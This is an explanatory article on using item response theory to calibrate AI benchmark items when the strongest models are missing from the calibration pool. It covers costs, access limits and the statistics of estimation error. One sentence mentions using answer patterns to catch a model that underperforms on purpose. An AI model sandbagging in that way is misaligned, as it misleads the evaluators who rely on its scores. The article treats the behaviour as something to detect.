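# Calibrating AI benchmark items when frontier models are stronger than the calibration pool

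## How AI models are used to calibrate test items

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to jointly estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard and informative each question is. Researchers now apply it to benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks for comparing AI models. Each question or task is an item, and each AI model in one fixed configuration is a respondent. Calibration means estimating the items' properties from the respondents' answers, and these respondents form the calibration pool.

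Calibrating items on weaker models can leave their difficulty poorly estimated in the range needed to measure a stronger one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) calibrated two multilingual benchmarks, one of arithmetic problems and one of multiple-choice questions, on instruction-following models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, because computing power was limited. A frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, would get nearly all the easy and middling items right, as would its rivals, so those items would barely separate them. The hard items could separate them, but nearly all the small models failed those items, and the pool's answers look much the same whether an item is slightly too hard for it or far too hard. The study lists this problem among its limitations, because larger models could change which items rank as difficult or discriminating.

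### The response matrix and the item curve

Calibration starts with a response matrix, which has one row per respondent, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 14,042 items in 57 subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as respondents, giving a matrix of about 14 million entries. Many of the rows were near-copies. The 1,000 models included only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and 50 combinations of model family and size.

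Most matrices are smaller and have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark, as Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*. In human testing, thousands of people answer a modest number of questions, but *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) puts the usual AI case at tens of thousands of items and only tens or hundreds of models. Asking the same model again does not help much with this shortage of models. It can reduce the noise in that model's row, but it adds no independent respondent, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

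IRT explains each cell by a property of the row and one or more properties of the column. The respondent has an ability, θ. The item has a difficulty, b, on the same scale as ability. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, only the gap between the two matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The two-parameter model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination, a, as well:

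P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The quantity a(θ − b) is the logarithm of the odds of success, and its unit is the logit. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by exp(a). The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c, for items that a respondent can get right by luck:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Setting c to zero gives back the two-parameter model, and fixing a at 1 as well gives the Rasch model.

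For a hard item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and no guessing, the chance of success plotted against ability θ is an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat for weak respondents and reaches only 5% at θ = 1, then rises to 18% at θ = 2, 50% at θ = 3, 82% at θ = 4 and 95% at θ = 5. It is steepest at θ = 3. With a = 0.5 and the same difficulty, the curve would rise more gradually, from 27% at θ = 1 to 73% at θ = 5. If the original item were a multiple-choice question with four options and c = 0.25, its curve would start from 25%. A respondent at θ = 1 would then succeed 29% of the time, almost always by luck, and one at θ = 3 would succeed 62.5% of the time.

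Researchers disagree about which formula suits AI models. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, chose the Rasch model because, where it holds, different suitable pools yield the same item difficulties up to a constant shift, a property that richer models weaken. But the Rasch model assumes that all items have equal discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks. They rejected it on all eight, with discrimination varying about tenfold within each, and found that adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark at most. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) nevertheless uses the three-parameter form, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100% for items that even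 very able models sometimes miss. The two-parameter model is the usual compromise, and the worked examples here use it.

### Joint calibration

Neither the respondents' abilities nor the item parameters are known in advance, so both must be estimated from the response matrix. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes the classical way to do this, Birnbaum's method. It starts with rough abilities, such as each respondent's number of correct answers, and treats them as true to estimate each item's a and b by an ordinary logistic regression of the item's column on ability. It then treats the item estimates as true to re-estimate each respondent's ability from its row, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Both steps seek a high likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed matrix. This probability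 is a product over all the cells, assuming that a respondent's answers are independent of each other given its ability.

When every ability is treated as a free unknown, each new respondent adds another unknown, and for a fixed set of items the estimates need not converge on the true values however large the pool grows. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by assuming a distribution for the abilities, commonly a standard normal, and averaging over it. The choice of method may matter little, since Wang's team fitted their data both ways and found nearly the same order of difficulties. The size of the pool and the distribution of abilities in it matter more. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response matrices modelled on six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions. They found that the classical estimators could become infeasible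 on large benchmarks, and that the faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

Analysts often stabilize such fits with a prior, a distribution assumed for a parameter before they see the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their pool of up to 192 models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked those items' discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept 28% of their discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

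The data cannot determine the scale's origin (where zero lies) or its unit, so the analyst has to choose both. Subtracting m from every ability and difficulty, dividing the results by s, and multiplying every discrimination by s leaves the product a(θ − b) unchanged, along with every predicted probability. In the Rasch model, fixing a = 1 already sets the unit, so only the origin is free. Wang and colleagues make the abilities of their pool add up to zero. Many programs give the pool a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The research organisation Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the scale used by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, 200 points correspond to a threefold change in the odds of solving a task, according to its evaluation of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

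So a difficulty of 3 in one paper may not equal a difficulty of 3 in another. Discriminations have the same problem, and papers also use different notation for them. Takayama and Shimizu follow an older convention that multiplies a by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in their tables is about 1.7 in the formulas above.

### Scoring a new model against frozen items

When a new model appears, the evaluator can add its row to the matrix and recalibrate every item. This takes more work as the collection grows, and it also moves the scale, so last year's ability estimates can't be compared with this year's. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, argues for keeping the old item parameters fixed, as human testing has long done. The only unknown for a new model is then its ability, θ, which the evaluator estimates by finding the value that makes the model's answers most probable.

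In the two-parameter model the solution has a simple form. The estimate of θ is the ability at which the expected score equals the observed score, where each item counts in proportion to its discrimination:

Σ a·x = Σ a·P(θ)

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sums run over the items that the model answered. Both a and b come from the pool, and the new model's answers cannot correct them. If a test consists of items like the hard one above and a new model solves half of them, its estimated ability is 3. If calibration on the pool had mistakenly set the difficulty of those items at 2, the same answers would have given the model an ability of 2. Evaluators commonly report a standard error with such a score, but they calculate it as if the item parameters were exact, so it would not reflect the mistake.

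### What calibrated items are for

If every model answers every item, IRT changes little. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) finds that Rasch ability estimates are effectively identical to common leaderboard metrics when the test set is the same. IRT helps when models answer different items, or only a few.

One use is a short fixed test that predicts a model's score on the full benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) choose 100 items from MMLU, run a new model on only those, and estimate its ability with the item parameters held fixed. They then predict the model's probability of success on each of the thousands of remaining items and combine these probabilities with the observed answers to estimate the full score. In their tests, the estimate was off by about 2% on average.

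Adaptive testing picks items one at a time, as the GRE has long done. The evaluator gives the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the answer, and stops once the estimate is precise enough. Fisher information measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about a parameter. For ability in the two-parameter model it is a²P(1 − P), which peaks where the respondent has an even chance of answering correctly. Truong and colleagues report an adaptive system for 172 language models that recovered accuracy on 22 benchmarks to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the items. The hard item described earlier has an information value of 0.56 for a respondent at θ = 3, 0.10 at θ = 1 and 0.02 at θ = 0. An adaptive test for a strong model will therefore tend to select items like this one, and it relies on their recorded parameters both to select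 them and to interpret the answers.

Evaluators also rank models by θ, and sometimes use the fitted probabilities to detect improbable patterns of answers. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones, for example, may be underperforming on purpose.

Maia Polo and colleagues trace the method's use on language models to a 2016 proposal by John Lalor and colleagues. They also cite two 2021 studies that used it to examine saturated benchmarks and to rank models. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied it to video-game-playing programs in 2018 and cautioned that the results depend on the population of systems studied.

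IRT has become a standard tool in research on cheaper tests and in attempts to put many benchmarks on one scale, but developers mostly publish percentages. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, call IRT "the bedrock for contemporary AI evaluations" but also observe that nearly all evaluations still report simple averages. Epoch AI's index, described in *Methodology*, uses IRT with whole benchmarks as the "items". CAISI used a related approach for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and devotes an appendix to the method in its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the work on safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera's team.

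### Range restriction and a pool for the examples

All these uses assume that the pool resembles future models, at least in its spread of ability. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the abilities in their pool of nine models must cover those of the models they want to measure, and that nothing guarantees this for future models. A pool suffers from range restriction when it covers only part of the ability range over which the items will be used.

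Their procedure keeps an item only if at least one of the nine models solves it between 20% and 80% of the time, on the grounds that the other items contribute almost nothing to measuring models within the pool's range. This saves money and loses little information about those models, but some of the discarded items may be the ones needed to measure a stronger model. When a model falls outside the range, the procedure generates new items near that model's limit, but their difficulties still come from the same nine models. If the new model is stronger than all nine, most of them will fail most of the new items.

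Range restriction and small pool size are separate problems. More respondents improve item estimates, as *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) confirms. The thousand models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* gave very stable difficulty estimates, with a correlation of 0.992 between two random halves of the pool calibrated separately. But both halves came from the same leaderboard of open-weight models and had much the same upper ability limit, so their agreement doesn't show how the items would behave for a model above that limit.

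A lack of hard items is a separate problem, which can occur even when the calibration pool includes strong models. The twelve models in the study by Zhou and colleagues included strong ones such as DeepSeek-V3, with estimated abilities well above 3.0, but the difficulties of the items, drawn from eleven benchmarks, rarely exceeded 1.0.

The worked examples from here on use an invented pool of 40 models, ten each at θ = −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the hard item described earlier, with a = 1.5, b = 3 and no guessing. The examples keep this scale, although a program that standardised the pool to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would give a = 1.68 and b = 3.13. The true values are known only because the case is invented, and they can be compared with estimates from the pool.

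| Ability of the ten models | Chance that each solves the hard item | Expected correct answers from the ten |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06% | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.25% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47 |

The whole pool should produce about 0.6 correct answers to this item. Ten models at θ = 3 would produce five.

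## Why the strongest models are missing from calibration data

### Which models the pools contain

The invented pool stops at θ = 1 by design, whereas real pools stop where adding another model became too expensive or difficult, often well below the frontier.

The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters and belonged to families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Pythia. The study's recent group consists of families such as Llama-3 and Qwen2, which came out in 2024. The pool has no closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, and the study leaves open whether its findings extend to them.

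In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The researchers warn that treating the entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the dominant model families.

The 192 respondents in the safety calibration by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues range from open-weight models with 1 billion parameters to models with about a trillion. They include closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families, but most of the closed models are small or old. The GPT-5 generation appears only in its "mini" and "nano" sizes. The only model from Anthropic's largest line at the time, Claude Opus 4, was one of 23 models left out of the comparisons between benchmarks because they lacked answers on at least one benchmark.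 Some of the stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, remained in those comparisons.

Leaving out the most capable models affects safety and capability benchmarks differently. On most of these safety benchmarks, a high θ means a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests or to answer truthfully, which a very capable model does not necessarily have. Omitting the most capable models may therefore change the range of θ very little. On a knowledge or reasoning benchmark, omitting them removes the top of the range.

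Researchers can also reuse old results. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used model answers from HELM, Stanford's public collection of model evaluations. The answers came from 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 MMLU items, and from 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Reusing answers saves the cost of running the models again, but the pool can't include models newer than those in the archive.

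### What it costs to run a frontier model

Calibrating with the strongest models is expensive because each respondent has to answer all or a large share of the items, and reasoning models write out long working before each answer. In the main experiments of *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a typical answer to a hard mathematics, science or coding question took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B cost $0.40 per million in the price list that *Reasoning Shift* used.

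With answers of that length, one pass through a benchmark as large as MMLU would cost $3,500 to $21,000 for GPT-6 Astra and $28 to $170 for Gemma. MMLU's own questions need less reasoning, so these figures apply to a benchmark of the same size with harder items. One Astra row costs as much as 125 Gemma rows, so a researcher who judges a pool by its size will buy the Gemma rows.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports actual token usage for a benchmark of 820 problems built at Meta. Each configuration used about 56 million inference tokens for five attempts at every problem, or nearly 14,000 tokens per attempt. If all of them were output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price, one respondent would cost about $2,800. Grading with a single language model as judge added roughly 20 million tokens per configuration. Token use rose roughly exponentially with an item's estimated difficulty, so the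 hard items, for which calibration most needs strong respondents, are also the most expensive to run.

Agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can cost more per item. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. That is about $1.84 per attempt and $4,400 per model. At that average cost per model, testing a pool of 192 models would cost about $850,000. Running a frontier model once on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829.

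Price doesn't follow ability closely, so some high-scoring models cost much less to run than others. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published costs for its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. Among the ten highest-scoring models shown, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points at $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

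These scores are for the models at maximum effort. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost only $0.98 per task but scored 35. An evaluator who uses low effort to save money can list Opus 5.5 in the calibration pool, but its responses will be much weaker than at maximum effort.

Limits on answer length can weaken a strong model in the same way. Fonseca Rivera's team allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, which is ample for a refusal but too little for long reasoning. *PluraMath* (2026), a set of mathematics problems in 22 languages, capped reasoning at 2,000 tokens. To save money, it also tested the proprietary models with only one prompt design, while the mid-sized open models got all three. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that evaluations with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. Collecting fair results for a frontier agent may therefore cost more than a standard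 budget allows.

### Models, answers and items that outsiders cannot get

A larger budget does not help when the developer withholds the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's June review of the model's cyber capabilities. Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index by four points in June, but Artificial Analysis noted that it was unavailable at the time. Artificial Analysis also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October, when only selected users had access. Artificial Analysis could test Carbon, but a university group without access could not have added it to a calibration pool.

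Early access is often limited. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety and security researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Some now get days to run tests when they used to get weeks. These limits affect calibration more than a short test because calibration requires thousands of answers from each respondent.

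Developers run their own models on many benchmarks, but they mostly publish totals, which are not enough for calibration. Under the Rasch model, a score of 70% on 1,000 items is enough to place an AI model on an existing scale, but estimating the item parameters requires knowing which 300 items it failed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues find that leaderboards also release results mainly as aggregates and in inconsistent forms, so they have started OpenEval, a public repository of item-level answers.

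Private items are another difficulty, because testing a closed model usually means sending the items to its developer, who could train on them. Some owners of private items take precautions even with open models. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the operators of the benchmark WeirdML run open Chinese models through third-party providers to protect their items, and that the evaluation group METR and Epoch AI do the same. The weights of a closed model are not publicly available for other providers to host.

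Concern about training on test items has not kept frontier models out of the best-funded private tests. Patel and colleagues use services whose agreements forbid training on the items, and evaluations with private test sets or withheld answers now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. But outsiders cannot add a model to a response matrix when they do not have the items.

### The distance between open and closed models

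A pool of only open-weight models falls short of the frontier by at least as much as the best open model does. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on 3 December 2026 by counting the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Earlier, in May, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

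The lag depends on the subject. Barry estimates it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months for a visual test about assembling furniture. The operators of WeirdML estimate that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, although faults at third-party providers may have lowered the open models' scores on private tests.

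A few months can make a large difference in how many hard items a model solves. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 12 points behind the leader. The best models with released weights scored 32. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%, and the best model with released weights 13%. Most of the open-weight models solved less than 10%.

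Success rates of 63% and 13% are 2.4 logits apart, which would be a gap of 2.4 units of ability if all the tasks had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. In the invented example, the hard item lies 2 units above the best models in the pool.

Many pools also lack the best open models. These can have around a trillion parameters and need far more hardware to run than a model with 20 billion.

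### Why the missing models are not a random sample

Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the data. Missing respondents would then make a pool smaller but, on average, no weaker. In AI calibration, stronger models are more likely to be missing. The strongest models tend to reason at the greatest length, and they are the most likely to be closed, restricted or too new to be in an archive.

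Suppose the invented pool of 40 is what remains of a population of 60 that also had ten models at θ = 2 and ten at θ = 3. All 60 should give about 7.4 correct answers to the hard item. Losing 20 models at random would leave about 5 correct answers on average, while losing the 20 strongest leaves about 0.6. Both pools have 40 models and fill the same number of cells, so a paper that reported only its pool size would describe them identically.

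Leaving out the strongest models removes evidence about an item's curve above the pool's ability range, but it does not distort the true curve within that range. A model at θ = 1 has a 4.7% chance of solving the hard item whether or not stronger models are in the pool. IRT software handles scattered missing responses well because it can estimate a model's ability from its other responses, but it has no responses to use for a model that is absent altogether.

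Selection that depends on the answers themselves can do more damage. If developers released item-level data only for benchmarks on which their models did unusually well, the items would look easier than they are. Technical failures can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Patel and colleagues found that some attempts at hard problems came back cut short or empty at high reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 failed this way on 2.3% of attempts at its highest setting. Counting these as wrong answers put the model's raw average below its average at the next lower setting, while treating them as missing restored the expected order. The GIM team believes the infrastructure caused the failures, in which case treating them as missing is reasonable. But if the model ran out of tokens because it could not solve the problem, treating the attempt as missing makes the item look too easy.

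### What a thousand models cannot fix

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* shows how reliable a calibration can become through size alone. The two random halves of its calibration correlate at 0.992, which implies a reliability of 0.996 for the full calibration under the standard Spearman–Brown correction. Few calibrations of AI benchmarks come close to this reliability.

The highest estimated ability in the full pool is 3.14, but item difficulties reach 7.12. Difficulty estimates for the hardest items are therefore extrapolations in both halves of the pool, and they can agree closely and still be wrong.

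The random split was also an easier test than it looks, because it put near-copies of the same model in both halves. The researchers consider this redundancy harmless for item parameters estimated from so many models. They may be right about the estimates, but the redundancy makes agreement between the halves weaker evidence. Splitting the pool by model family would have been a stricter test.

A reliable difficulty estimate can still be misleading, as it is for items with wrong answer keys. Other researchers had rechecked 5,984 of the items and flagged 374 as faulty. The faulty items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. Any two large groups of models would yield high difficulty estimates for such items, since a model that answers correctly gets no credit.

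A comparison of model generations in the study's appendix is more directly relevant to the problem. The researchers calibrated the items separately on 99 early models, from families such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama-2, and on 606 more recent ones. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832. Estimation noise, mostly from the smaller early group, would have limited the correlation to about 0.967 even if the true difficulties had been identical, so noise explains only a small part of the drop from 0.992.

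Changing the generation of models therefore altered the difficulties much more than changing models at random did. Rising ability may not be the only reason, since the generations also differ in their training data and may have seen different test items. The comparison also does not include frontier models, because both groups consist of open-weight models. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the difficulties would stay the same for stronger models.

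Differences between model families support the same conclusion. The study compared models of similar overall ability from different families and checked whether their chances of answering particular items correctly still differed. Compared with the Llama models, Yi showed at least a moderate difference on 30% of items, Mixtral on 43% and Solar on 45%. If open families differ on this many items, closed families may also have their own patterns, which adding more Llama variants would not reveal.

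### Pools that start at the frontier

Some evaluators do the opposite and test the strongest models first. The GIM calibration used 53 respondents. One was a pilot group of people working with AI, and the other 52 were models run at particular reasoning settings, mostly recent frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven models supplied 35 of these 52 configurations, so the number of independent models is smaller. The weakest respondents were mostly models run without reasoning. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had an ability of 0.17 with medium reasoning and −0.85 with reasoning off.

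This gives Patel and colleagues a range of about three logits, but relatively little evidence about models that are weak because they are small or old. A capable model without its reasoning step may fail different items than a small model does.

Artificial Analysis went further when it chose physics questions for its index. It started from the 70 research-level questions of CritPt v2 and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. It did not use weaker models' results to choose the questions. The 40 remaining questions separate the leading models well, with GPT-6 Astra solving 72% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solving 61%.

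Calibrating the 30 removed questions on those seven models would run into the opposite of the usual problem. Because all 35 answers to each question were correct, the data could not show whether a question was trivial or only slightly too easy for frontier models. That does no harm in a ranking of frontier models, but it would matter to someone who wanted to use the same questions to measure a model small enough for a phone.

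Weak models missing from the pool are much easier to add than missing frontier models. Small open models are free to download and cost little to run, and old ones remain available, so an evaluator can add them later for tens of dollars per model. Adding one frontier model may cost thousands of dollars, and sometimes the evaluator cannot get access to it at any price.

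## What weak models reveal about a hard item

When a calibration pool lacks the strongest models, an evaluator must estimate a hard item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from models that mostly fail it. Fisher information measures how much those failures can contribute to the estimates. The unknowns here are a and b, rather than a model's ability as in adaptive testing.

### The information in one answer

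Take one respondent of known ability θ, and let x be 1 if it solves the item and 0 if it does not. The logarithm of the likelihood of its answer is

x·ln P + (1 − x)·ln(1 − P)

where P depends on the logit a(θ − b). If the logit rises slightly, this log-likelihood changes at the rate x − P, the gap between the actual answer and its predicted chance. The logit itself changes at the rate θ − b as a grows, and at the rate −a as b grows. Multiplying these rates gives (x − P)(θ − b) for a and −a(x − P) for b. Fisher information is the average of the squares and products of these two expressions. Since the average of (x − P)² is P(1 − P), one respondent contributes the following matrix:

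| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | P(1 − P) · (θ − b)² | P(1 − P) · −a(θ − b) |
| b | P(1 − P) · −a(θ − b) | P(1 − P) · a² |

The analyst adds up these matrices over the pool and inverts the sum. The square roots of the inverse's two diagonal entries are the standard errors of a and b. Bjermo, Fackle‐Fornius and Miller (2025), in *Optimizing calibration designs with uncertainty in abilities*, use the same matrix to decide which human examinees should try which new items.

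Every entry contains P(1 − P), the variance of the answer, which shrinks towards zero as failure becomes certain. The example item has a = 1.5 and b = 3, so a model at θ = −2 has a 0.06% chance of solving it. That model would fail at least 99.7% of the time whether the difficulty were 2 or 5, so its failure does almost nothing to distinguish the two values. Results from a model at θ = 1 distinguish them better, because it would succeed 18% of the time if the difficulty were 2 and 0.2% of the time if it were 5. A success by the weaker model would be strong evidence, but it is so unlikely that it adds little to the average information.

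| Ability | Information about b from one model | Share of the pool's total |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0012 | 0.9% |
| −1 | 0.0055 | 4.2% |
| 0 | 0.024 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 0.102 | 76.5% |

The ten best models in the hypothetical pool provide three quarters of its information about the item's difficulty, b, and the twenty weakest provide about 5%. About 450 models at θ = −2 would provide as much information as one model at θ = 3.

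Real response matrices contain many such uninformative pairs. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) refitted the twelve-model data of Zhou and colleagues, which cover 29,309 items, and calculated how much information each item gives about a model's ability at various ability levels. At the bottom of the ability range, 70% of the items gave practically no information (below 0.0001), and at the top 88% gave practically none. These figures are for information about ability (θ), but in the two-parameter model an answer carries exactly as much information about difficulty (b), because the two enter the model only through their difference.

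### Standard errors for the example item

There is a 53% chance that no model in the pool solves the example item. The next table compares this item with one that has the same discrimination but a difficulty of 0, which is well inside the pool's range.

| | Item with b = 3 | Item with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct answers from 40 models | 0.61 | 15.5 |
| Standard error of b if the analyst knows a | 0.87 | 0.27 |
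| Standard error of b if the analyst estimates both | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Standard error of a if the analyst knows b | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Standard error of a if the analyst estimates both | 2.2 | 0.46 |

Having to estimate a as well as b barely increases the standard error of b for the item at 0, but quadruples it for the hard item. Two standard errors either side of the hard item's true difficulty would run from −4 to 10, more than three times the width of the pool.

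Psychometricians worked out such errors for human tests more than forty years ago. Thissen and Wainer (1982), in *Some standard errors in item response theory*, derived them for the one-, two- and three-parameter models, and their 1983 report *Item Response Theory* for the US Air Force tabulates the results. They assumed that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. For items with a = 1.5 and no guessing, their tables give these standard errors for a pool of 100:

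| Difficulty | Error of b, a known | Error of b, both estimated | Error of a, both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the pool's size, so a standard error of 0.1 for b requires about 250 respondents for the item at 0 and about 9,500 for the item at 3. Few AI calibrations use anywhere near 9,500 models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks with pools of 29 to 82 models. By these tables, an item three standard deviations above the average of such a pool would have a standard error of 1.8 with 29 models and 1.1 with 82.

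A normal pool of 40 would give a standard error of about 1.5 for b, less than half that of the invented pool. The invented pool is slightly weaker on average, but most of the difference in standard error comes from the upper tail. Forty draws from a normal distribution would include about six respondents above θ = 1, one of them above 2, and these few would supply much of the information about b. The invented pool has no respondents above 1.

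### How slope and location trade off

Estimating two parameters is so much harder than estimating one because of the matrix's off-diagonal entry, −a(θ − b), which is positive for a model below the item's difficulty and negative for a model above it. When an item sits in the middle of a pool, the positive and negative entries largely cancel, and the analyst can estimate a and b almost independently. All 40 models lie below the hard item, so their entries are all positive and add up. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.97, compared with −0.17 for the item at 0.

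With so strong a correlation, the analyst can raise the estimate of a and lower the estimate of b with hardly any effect on the fit. A steep curve that begins to rise just above the pool and a shallow curve centred far above it predict nearly the same failures, as these three curves do:

| Curve | Expected solves by the ten models at θ = 1 | Expected solves by the other thirty | Chance of no solves | Success rate of a model at θ = 3 |
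|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 1.93 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 53% | 96% |
| a = 1.5, b = 3 (true) | 0.47 | 0.14 | 53% | 50% |
| a = 0.75, b = 5.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 54% | 13% |

If no model solves the item, the pool's answers cannot distinguish between these curves. If exactly one model solves it, and that model is at θ = 1, the evidence favours the steepest curve over the shallowest by a factor of less than two. Yet a model at θ = 3 would almost always solve the item if the steepest curve were correct, and usually fail it if the shallowest were.

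The pool gives its best estimate of the chance of success at an ability of about 0.7, where the informative answers are concentrated. All three curves put that chance near 3%. Thissen and Wainer point out that poorly determined parameters may still produce an item curve that fits the data well, which is reassuring for predictions within the pool's range. For a stronger model, the evaluator needs the part of the curve above that range, where the three curves diverge.

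The main problem with the ten best models is that they all lie below the item's difficulty, b, and the analyst needs respondents on both sides of it to separate b from the slope, a. If b were known, a model at θ = 1 would supply 93% of the most information that any single respondent can give about this item's a. According to *Application of Optimal Designs to Item Calibration*, the best design for the two-parameter model places respondents evenly at two abilities, one 1.5434/a below the difficulty and the other the same distance above it, where the chances of success are about 18% and 82%. For the example item these abilities are 1.97 and 4.03, and the entire pool lies below 1.97. A group placed exactly at the difficulty would not be enough either, because θ − b is zero there and an answer gives no information about the slope. *Specifying Optimum Examinees for Item Parameter Estimation in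 Item Response Theory* (Stocking, 1990) works out the most useful abilities for each parameter separately.

Analysts can avoid the trade-off by making an assumption about the slope. If they put a normal prior on the slope a, with its mean at the true value of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of b drops from 3.5 to 1.1. The standard error of a becomes 0.49, barely below the 0.50 that the prior would give without any answers. The pool's answers therefore add almost no information about the slope, and the gain in precision for b comes from the prior.

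The prior on the slope, a, helps only if it is right. A curve with a = 1 that predicts the same number of solves has a difficulty of 4.2, so an analyst who was confident that a was close to 1 would report a difficulty more than one unit too high, with a small standard error. The Rasch model is the extreme case because it fixes a single slope for all items. This makes difficulty estimates for hard items steadier, but it shifts the estimate for any item whose true slope differs.

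Mandujano Reyes had the same problem when adding error margins to a fitted model. Allowing both a and b to be uncertain produced badly calibrated predictions of held-out answers, with predicted and actual success rates differing by 0.18 to 0.26 on average. Ten times as much fitting data made no difference, but holding a fixed at its estimate reduced the gap to about 0.08. Mandujano Reyes attributes the poor calibration to the approximation, which assumes normally distributed errors and works badly when two uncertain quantities are multiplied together. Fixing a is sensible for predicting answers from the twelve models in the data, which also supplied the held-out answers. For a hard item, though, it means using the 0.87 in the table above when 3.5 would better reflect the uncertainty.

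### Why the formulas are too optimistic

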